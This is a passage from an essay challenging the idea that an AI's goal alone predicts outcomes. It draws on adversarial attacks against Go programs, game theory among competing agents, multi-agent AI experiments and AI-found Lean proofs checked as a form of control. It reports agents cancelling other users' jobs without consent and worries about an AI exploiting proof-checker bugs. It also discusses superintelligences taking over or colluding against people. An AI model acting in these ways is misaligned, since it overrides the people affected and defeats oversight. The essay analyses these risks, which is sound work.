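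Skill can therefore make up for a missing rook only if the opponent makes mistakes. Leela and a superintelligence would both almost certainly lose to a perfect player if they started without a rook. The heater that couldn't warm the room at −10 °C had a similar problem, except that it had no opponent whose mistakes could help it.

But a head start is not very reassuring. Nakamura expected the missing rook to matter more than it did, and was surprised to lose. People facing a superintelligence might begin with nearly all the money, weapons and computers, and overestimate that advantage in the same way. Leela also has to start playing when the clock starts, whereas a superintelligence might be able to wait for a better position before acting.

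### What a winning record covers

A record of wins is good evidence of how a player will do against similar opponents and from similar positions. It is much weaker evidence for other opponents and positions, even if the player's goal and average strength stay the same.

Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent but wins only 3% of games against people who use the ring attack. If one opponent in a thousand uses it, KataGo will win about 99.9% of its games. If the attack becomes popular, that could fall to 3% without any change in KataGo. You can't predict this drop from the earlier record, because the drop depends on what opponents decide to do. People who badly want to beat KataGo are the most likely to look for a trick.

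This limits the second premise, but outcome predictions are still useful. You can still predict that KataGo will beat a professional who has never heard of the attack. For an AI acting in the world, it is harder to tell which situations are like those in its track record, because nobody has a complete list of the moves its opponents could make.

### Would a general intelligence fix the flaw?

Someone who accepts the second premise could reply that KataGo is a narrow program that can't learn from a defeat unless its developers retrain it. A general intelligence could go over the game, see how it lost and avoid large rings in future.

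That is probably right about a flaw that has already made it lose a game. Tseng and colleagues note that people understand the ring attack well enough to teach novices to defend against it. A superintelligence should be able to learn from the same explanation.

KataGo's own estimates showed no sign of trouble until just before the capture, and a flaw is harder to correct when it goes unnoticed. Searching for longer helped up to a point. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake after 1,600 visits, and with 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. In five harder positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. A general intelligence could question its methods in ways that KataGo's search can't, but it might not find every blind spot before an opponent did, and it couldn't learn from a defeat that let people switch it off.

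Saying that an agent with such a flaw isn't powerful enough to count would only make the premise true by definition.

### Opponents without a copy to practise on

Another reply is that real opponents rarely get to play millions of practice games against a fixed copy. Training Wang and colleagues' attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Nobody trying to stop a superintelligence could expect to practice against it like that, especially if it kept changing.

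This reply is strong if every opponent has to find a weakness alone. But once a program has found one, others may be able to use it with far less practice. Pelrine needed only the game records. Other people have used the ring attack to beat several more Go programs, including FineArt, whose code isn't public. KataGo changed a good deal between 2022 and 2024, but new versions of the attack kept working.

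An AI's developers have copies of it, so they can train attackers against it before releasing it. They can then repair the weaknesses they find, or leave some unrepaired as a way to stop the AI. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest that developers would miss some weaknesses.

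## Several strong agents with different goals

The programs that beat KataGo were bad at Go and won by exploiting one weakness. A superintelligence might also face opponents as capable as it is. The goals-only inference does not cover that case, because its fifth premise is that one agent, or one goal, decides the result.

### Two engines that both want to win

The best chess engines compete in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a 100-game final. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against a newcomer called Reckless in the final of the latest season, which ran from January to April 2026.

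Draws have become much less common, although engines have improved a lot and you might expect better defence to produce more of them. When Stockfish beat Leela in the final that finished in February 2019, 81 of the 100 games were draws.

The organisers reduce the number of draws by starting the games from positions that favour one side. TCEC explains in its notes on openings that closely matched engines would otherwise draw nearly 90% of their games, and that the luckier engine might win a final with 95 draws. For the 2025 final, most of the starting positions were "on the edge of a win and a draw", according to Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). The engines play each position twice, swapping colours, so neither gets an unfair advantage.

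Uski (2025) reported in *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* that Leela won one of 100 fast games against Stockfish, played without set openings, and drew the other 99. Stockfish lost that game because it ran out of time in a winning position.

If two engines are equally strong and both want to win, you can forecast that each will score about 50%. To forecast how many games will be drawn, you also need to know the starting positions. *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80*, a 2024 blog post, describes five consecutive pairs of games that each ended level. In four of the pairs, White won both games. You could have predicted the winners of those games from the starting position, but not from the engines' goals.

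### Both play well and both lose out

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. Often, though, two agents could both do well and don't.

Suppose two companies fish the same lake for one season. Each has an agent whose only goal is to maximise its company's profit, and each agent must choose between fishing lightly and fishing heavily. Heavy fishing catches more but leaves fewer fish for everyone. The profits, in thousands of pounds, are:

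| | B fishes lightly | B fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A fishes lightly | A 30, B 30 | A 10, B 40 |
| A fishes heavily | A 40, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

If B fishes lightly, A earns 40 by fishing heavily and 30 by fishing lightly. If B fishes heavily, A earns 20 by fishing heavily and 10 by fishing lightly. A earns more by fishing heavily either way, and so does B. Both agents therefore fish heavily and earn 20, although each would earn 30 if both fished lightly.

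This is a prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

You can predict what the agents will do here, but you need the table as well as their goals. If you reasoned only that two very capable agents want high profits and will therefore get them, you would be wrong. Making the agents cleverer wouldn't obviously help, because they have already chosen correctly. (Two copies of the same program might do better if each reasons that the other will choose as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound.)

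Thinking alike can also make agents do worse. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine AI agents with identical instructions each had to send a job to one of two resources, A or B, without seeing each other's choices. A could complete six jobs and B two. The agents saw a record showing that A had recently worked, and in all 24 runs of one version of the experiment, every agent chose A. Each time, three jobs failed and B went unused. Any one of the agents would have been certain to succeed by choosing B instead.

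### When several results are stable

Now suppose the two fishing companies must each choose a radio system so that their boats can warn each other about storms. Each company gains 10 if both choose the new system and 6 if both choose the old one. If they choose different systems, the radios don't work together and neither gains anything.

Both companies choosing the new system is stable, because a company that switched alone would lose 10. Both choosing the old system is also stable, because switching alone would lose 6. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The companies want the same thing, but even if they are perfectly rational, you can't be sure which system they will end up with. It might depend on what each expects the other to do, or on which system they bought last time.

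A game usually has more stable outcomes when it is repeated. Suppose the companies fish the lake every year, with no fixed end, and the lake recovers each winter. Each agent could fish lightly until the other cheats, then fish heavily for ever. An agent that cheats gains £10,000 this year and loses £10,000 in every later year. It is better off cheating only if it values next year's money at less than half of this year's.

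The same threat can support a less equal arrangement. Company A might fish heavily every third year, while B always fishes lightly. A then averages about £33,300 a year and B about £23,300. B would prefer the equal arrangement, but it still earns more than the £20,000 it would get if the deal collapsed, so a patient B accepts it. The companies could also swap roles. It is also stable for both companies to fish heavily every year.

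The folk theorem is a general result in game theory about repeated games. If players expect to keep meeting and care enough about the future, almost any set of average payoffs can be stable. The payoffs only have to be achievable and give each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. Rasmusen (1992) shows that over any limited stretch of an endlessly repeated game, equilibrium "imposes virtually no restrictions on observable behavior". Even if you knew both companies' goals and knew that their agents never make mistakes, you might be unable to rule out much about the next ten years.

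Small details of the set-up can matter a lot. If both agents know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to fish lightly in that year. Then neither has anything to lose by cheating the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the deal can fail from the start.

### A price that nobody chose

Three people each want to sell one share in a company, and will accept no less than £40, £45 and £55. Three others each want to buy one, and will pay no more than £60, £52 and £42. If they all trade at a single price, it should settle between £45 and £52, where two people want to sell and two want to buy.

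The sellers want a higher price and the buyers a lower one. The price could end up at £48 without anyone aiming for £48. Even if you know exactly what all six people want, you can only predict the price to within £7.

In a large market, news keeps moving the price, and a trader usually can't forecast which way it will move next. She can still predict that she won't find an easy profit. If everyone could see that a £50 share would be worth £60 next week, people would buy it today until the price was close to £60. (She may still earn a modest return over the years for taking the risk of owning shares.)

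Arbital compares this kind of price with a very capable agent. It calls an agent efficient if you can't predict any of its mistakes. Its estimates may still be wrong, just as a £50 share may turn out to be worth £20, but you can't tell beforehand whether they are too high or too low. Similarly, if you think you have found a better way to reach the agent's goal, you should expect its own plan to be at least as good, just as a chess player should expect an engine's strange move to be at least as good as the one they would have played.

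Comparing a strong agent to a market price is useful, but the two are hard to beat for different reasons. The agent looks for the best way to reach its goal. The market has no such goal, and its price is hard to beat because thousands of traders are each looking for a profit. You can therefore predict some outcomes for a group of agents that none of them wants, which fits Bostrom's 1998 remark that economic rationality would explain some of the behaviour of competing agents.

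These predictions also depend on the rules of the market. If an exchange bans bets on falling prices, a share may stay too expensive for a long time, even if many clever people know it is, because those who don't own the share can't push its price down.

### One AI agent for everyone, or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when AI agents act for different people who share something. They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings:

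- researchers sharing a computing budget overnight
- programmers trying to add their changes to a shared program before a deadline
- urgent patients trying to get appointments at a fully booked clinic
- groups ordering food or booking trips together

Not everyone could get everything they wanted, so the agents had to make trade-offs. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement. The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models when the agents in a team could send each other messages. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible. The clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the patient who had to move.

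| Setting | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Program deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

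With the computing budget, teams did even worse when they couldn't send messages, scoring 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But messages didn't always help. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes about the patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without messages and 69.5% with them.

Many of the failures were simple lapses. In at least 94% of the completed group orders and bookings, the agent that finalised the order had been sent the special request, but it had the message in view when it committed in only 47–67%. A larger share of agents also sat idle in larger teams. In the computing setting, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. A superintelligence would presumably read its messages and do its share of the work, so these results are weak evidence about how several superintelligences would behave.

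The agents also differed in how they treated each other. In the computing setting, agents using GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores. You couldn't have predicted which agents would interfere just from knowing that each was trying to help its own user.

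A low total shows that a group of agents can produce a poor result overall when each looks after one person. It doesn't show that every agent failed at its own task, because no agent in a team had the group's total as its goal.

### A shared goal isn't always enough

The fifth premise allows for several agents if they share one goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied such teams. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which target to favour.

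The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With two less capable models, the differences were only about 1 and 5 points.

Better models did not always make less safe teams. In another task, which involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or testing a team on one task, was a poor guide to how a team would do on a different task.

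The sepsis teams did worse largely because nobody took responsibility for the whole program. The programmers worked on their own parts and were less likely to test everything together or fix problems in other parts. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on this task.

The most reliable remedy was both to have the manager write a document setting out what the program had to do to be safe and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code. Asking the agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat.

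These experiments used only Anthropic's models, and the two targets left the agents to decide how much safety was worth. A more exact goal might have reduced the gap. But the same model with the same task instructions produced very different programs depending on how the researchers divided the work.

### Changing the rules instead of the goals

When several agents interact, forecasters have to predict both the agents' goals and the rules under which they interact. People who want a different result can try to change either.

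Suppose the government fines any company £15,000 for fishing heavily, and the agents still care only about profit. If B fishes lightly, A now earns £25,000 by fishing heavily and £30,000 by fishing lightly. If B fishes heavily, A earns £5,000 by fishing heavily and £10,000 by fishing lightly. Both agents therefore fish lightly, and each company earns £30,000.

A £5,000 fine would achieve nothing, since heavy fishing would still pay better. The effects of a new rule can be hard to predict. In *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess*, Qi (2026) proposes changing the rule that a chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, so that White would lose if White was responsible for the repetition. When Stockfish played against itself under this rule, there were fewer draws, and both White and Black could win more often. But punishing both sides for repetition gave White a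 bigger advantage, because Black relies more on repetition as a defence.

Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders and bookings that had gone wrong to test several rules. Letting only one lead agent finalise the order worked no better than rerunning the scenario unchanged. Stopping agents from finalising until they had read their messages worked much better. With Opus 5, 73.1% of reruns under this rule honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of unchanged reruns.

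At the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to use information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded in 95.3% of cases, better than the single agent had done without those instructions. The instructions partly changed the agents' goals, since they set their priorities. Setting an agent's goal can be hard to separate from setting the rules it works under.

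Rules also need someone to enforce them. A fishing company obeys the law because the government can collect the fine, but people might not be able to collect a fine from a superintelligence. Rules that the agents have their own reasons to enforce may work better. In the repeated fishing game, each company keeps to the deal because the other would retaliate. If people can steer the first AI systems towards a good arrangement like this, it could last after people lose the power to enforce it, because no single agent would gain by abandoning it, although the agents could still agree to abandon it together.

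### Could one agent take over?

A supporter of the fifth premise could reply that competition won't last, because one agent will eventually defeat the others. That agent would need a large enough lead to beat every rival, including any that joined forces, before they caught up. Being more capable would also have to be enough to win.

Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might defeat the world's combined armed forces if it had a 72-hour head start and a machine for making proteins. An AI has a harder task against rivals nearly as capable as itself than against people, and could stay slightly ahead of them for years without eliminating them. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish has won twelve seasons of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) in a row, but it won only 41 of the 100 games in the latest final.

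If one agent takes over, its goal may well determine what happens afterwards. To forecast the result before then, you would still have to predict which agent will win. That could depend on rules such as who can buy computer chips or whether rivals are allowed to share what they know.

### Could the agents act as one?

Another reply is that intelligent agents would see how wasteful their conflict was and make a deal. The two fishing agents could replace themselves with one agent that maximises the companies' combined profit, and the result would then depend on that single goal. The new agent would make both fleets fish lightly, because that brings in £60,000 in total, compared with £50,000 if one fleet fishes heavily and £40,000 if both do.

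Each agent would first have to check that the new agent had the agreed goal and that the other side hadn't held back any resources. Software might be better at this than people, because one program can let another inspect its code. But a superintelligence's code could be very hard to understand, even for another superintelligence.

The agents would also have to agree on how to divide the £60,000. Each company would earn £20,000 without a deal, so any split that gives both more than that is an improvement. Company A might get £39,000 and Company B £21,000, or the other way round. You can't tell which from their goals, since each wants as much as possible. A law that guaranteed B a minimum catch would strengthen B's bargaining position.

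A deal that is good for the agents may be bad for everyone else. When two shops agree to fix their prices, they act as one and their customers pay more. If superintelligences made a deal among themselves, people could be in the position of those customers, unless at least one of the agents cared what happened to people.

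## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

The sixth premise of the goals-only inference holds that an AI's goal fixes everything people care about, and that people can neither predict nor influence anything else. This leaves no room for control that doesn't require changing what an agent wants. For example, the customers of two price-fixing shops can't change what the shopkeepers want, but they can weigh the flour before paying.

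Mathematics is a good place to test the premise. In 2026, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so they now outperform people in at least part of the field. They also had an unusually clear goal, which was to prove or disprove a particular statement.

### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Someone who wants a theorem proved first states it exactly in Lean. A person or an AI then writes the proof as a series of small steps, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from Lean's rules.

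The kernel can check a proof without any information about how it was found. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check the answer is quick.

The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one people meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and nobody could prove it.

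The opposite mistake would be worse. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and the claim would be true only because it covered no cases. An AI could prove it in a line or two without solving any part of Fermat's problem.

Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed for the statement take up about 5,600 lines of code. The Xena post says its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

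### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this implies the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper explaining the argument.

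Mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). But few people expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of skilled forecasters gave only a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

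The order of events was also a surprise. In October, an OpenAI model had proved that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this ruled out a quarter of the strip in which the zeros could lie. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari calling it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH".

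Lean's users took about a day to confirm Alpöge's proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
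4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length, and it passed the same kind of checks.

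People were therefore sure that the proof was right before they understood why it worked. Rubinstein's guide to the argument was 265 pages long by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove. By contrast, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November.

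### Which problems fell

Alpöge's proof is a single success, so it can't show how well anyone could have predicted it. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is more useful for judging predictability because the company also disclosed roughly how many problems its model had attempted.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 of them (about 9%). Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were settled in special cases. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

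The model had the same task each time, so anyone who knew only that it was trying to settle each problem and was very good at mathematics would have had to make the same forecast for all 4,000. Predicting success would have been wrong about nine times in ten. Predicting failure would have been right that often, but would have missed every result that made the release worth reading.

A track record wouldn't necessarily have fixed this. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. Anyone who applied that rate to the new list would have expected about 1,800 results. The two lists presumably differed in difficulty, but nobody could have inferred the difference from the model's goal.

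The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with Lean code, and a Lean proof containing that error wouldn't have compiled.

Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been formally checked. According to Xena, 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, though a reader who saw only the word "Lean" might have assumed it did.

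### Which way they fell

Even if you had known that an AI would solve a problem, you couldn't always have predicted from its goal whether the answer would be yes or no.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs. If you squash the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles, you get five. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

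In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) describes the result as a counterexample that nine mathematicians checked. One of them, Thomas Bloom, had pointed out seven months earlier that some "solutions" OpenAI claimed for other Erdős problems were already in the published literature.

The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. It claims that if such a rule passes a test guaranteeing that you can undo it locally, then another rule of the same kind undoes it everywhere. By July 2026, someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a rule in three dimensions that passes the test but can't be undone. Tao remarked in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up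 in a brute-force search.

These weren't isolated cases. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, 78 were counterexamples.

People can often guess whether a conjecture will turn out to be true, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis, but they guess from mathematical evidence, such as the many cases already calculated. Knowing the goal doesn't help them guess, because "settle this conjecture" is the same goal whether the conjecture is true or false.

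### Control without knowing the goal

You can predict that if an AI's proof passes Lean's check, the theorem is true, regardless of how clever the AI is or what its goals are. A proof from an AI that was trying to mislead you would be just as good, provided that it passed and you had read the theorem's statement carefully.

This contradicts the second half of the sixth premise, because people decided what would count as a proof and rejected everything else. They did not need to foresee any of the 17 million lines or find out whether Claude has goals.

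The method requires a checker that works. In 2026, AI systems became very good at finding software bugs, including bugs in Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug to get a false proof accepted, because that could be easier than finding a real one. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he hasn't seen an AI try this unless asked to. He thinks the proper remedy is a checker that has been mathematically proved reliable.

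Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a proof checker called con-leche and proved that it can't accept a false proof as long as standard set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof too, so readers don't have to rely only on Claude to vouch for a program that checks Claude's work. Leonardo de Moura (2026) warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that there could still be faults in the software that turns con-leche's code into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, because the same fault is very unlikely to affect both versions.

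The proof file itself can also be dangerous. The Xena post says that Anthropic asked its author to look at 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem. The author ran the code in an isolated part of the computer, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. The people who checked the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an inert copy for a similar reason.

### Checking the answer or checking the system

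Bostrom and Yudkowsky would check what a general AI is trying to do rather than each thing it does. They compare its makers to an engineer who promises that his plane is very safe but doesn't know whether it will flap its wings or inflate itself. They admit that this sounds bad, but find it hard to see what other guarantee is possible for a system that will face situations nobody imagined.

Mathematics offers another guarantee because a proof has no effect until somebody accepts it. An AI that runs a power grid changes the grid every time it acts, so checking its actions afterwards may be too late. Engineers could inspect its plans first, but they would have to predict each plan's consequences, and they could miss some if the system were much smarter than they are.

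Verifying what a system is trying to do is also difficult. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, published in 1953, as one of the known limits on predicting software. According to the theorem, if some programs show a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly determine for every possible program whether it shows that behaviour.

If a method could always tell whether a program will ever print "boo", it could also be used to tell whether any given program finishes. For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "boo". The new program prints "boo" exactly when P finishes, so predicting whether it prints "boo" also predicts whether P finishes.

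Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In his proof, a program applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. The same approach yields, for any automatic check on self-improvement, an update that the check misjudges.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print "boo". Yampolskiy quotes two researchers who say there are fundamental limits on verifying that "a particular piece of code" will always behave well, unless we run it. That claim is too strong if it applies to every piece of code. Con-leche comes with a proof about how it will behave, and running it could not have established the same result, because nobody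 can feed it every possible false proof.

So developers could get around Rice's theorem by using only systems they have proved safe, but with today's AI it's hard even to say what they should prove. Nobody has defined "is trying to do what people want" as exactly as "never accepts a false proof", and researchers who look inside a neural network for its goals have so far found only parts of an answer.

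### What nobody thought to ask for

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted it. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. The computer check didn't assess credit, because credit isn't part of the theorem.

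OpenAI's solution to another Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes, had caused a row in September. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Alpöge had made on the same problem, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. Their work built on a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Williams reports that critics accused OpenAI of bullying Buckmaster and Alpöge. Checking the Lean code could not show whether the accusation was fair, because the code would be equally valid either way.

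Mathematicians also want to understand proofs. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is sure that if people understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could do all sorts of new things with them. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises that future releases will have better citations and clearer explanations, neither of which Lean can check.

A missing citation is a mild example of a side effect, which is something an agent causes while pursuing its goal that isn't part of the goal. Williams recalls an extreme example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computers to help it find a proof. Lean would accept that proof as readily as Alpöge's. Similarly, the final position of a chess game can show that White won, but not whether White paid somebody to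 attack Black.

This is a problem for the first half of the sixth premise, that the goal fixes everything we care about. The goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't determine what happens to the solar system, so you could correctly predict that Bostrom's AI would succeed without predicting the part of the outcome that matters most to the people living there.

A supporter could reply that this was a bad goal, and that the AI's makers should have told it to prove the hypothesis without harming anyone. That would help, but the same problem would arise with anything else they forgot to mention. If the right goal is defined as one that includes everything people care about, the first half of the premise is true, but that doesn't help anyone write such a goal.

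People can also limit side effects without changing the goal, by capping how much computing an AI can use. The average result in OpenAI's October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. An AI that can't get more than a fixed amount of computing can't turn the solar system into computers, whatever its goal. A superintelligence might find a way around the cap, so someone would have to enforce it, and a proof checker wouldn't help with that.

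### Tasks without a checker

Few tasks come with anything like Lean's proof checker. Programmers can run tests, but tests cover only the cases someone thought of. A doctor can check whether a patient's fever has gone down, but might have to wait twenty years to learn whether the drug was safe. For much work, including most of politics, people don't agree on what a correct answer is.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Williams imagines a world where AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), Marcus writes that OpenAI's October results could be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean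 in a field where computers can check the answers.

It would be fortunate if AI remained strongest at work that people can easily check, such as mathematical proofs. If it becomes equally strong at other work, people will have very capable systems doing work that nobody can check in the same way.

People may still be able to check parts of an AI's work. A couple whose wedding an AI has planned can confirm that the hall is free on the day and that the total cost is under their budget. But they can't run a program to check whether the two families will get along, or whether the AI got the hall by cancelling someone else's booking.
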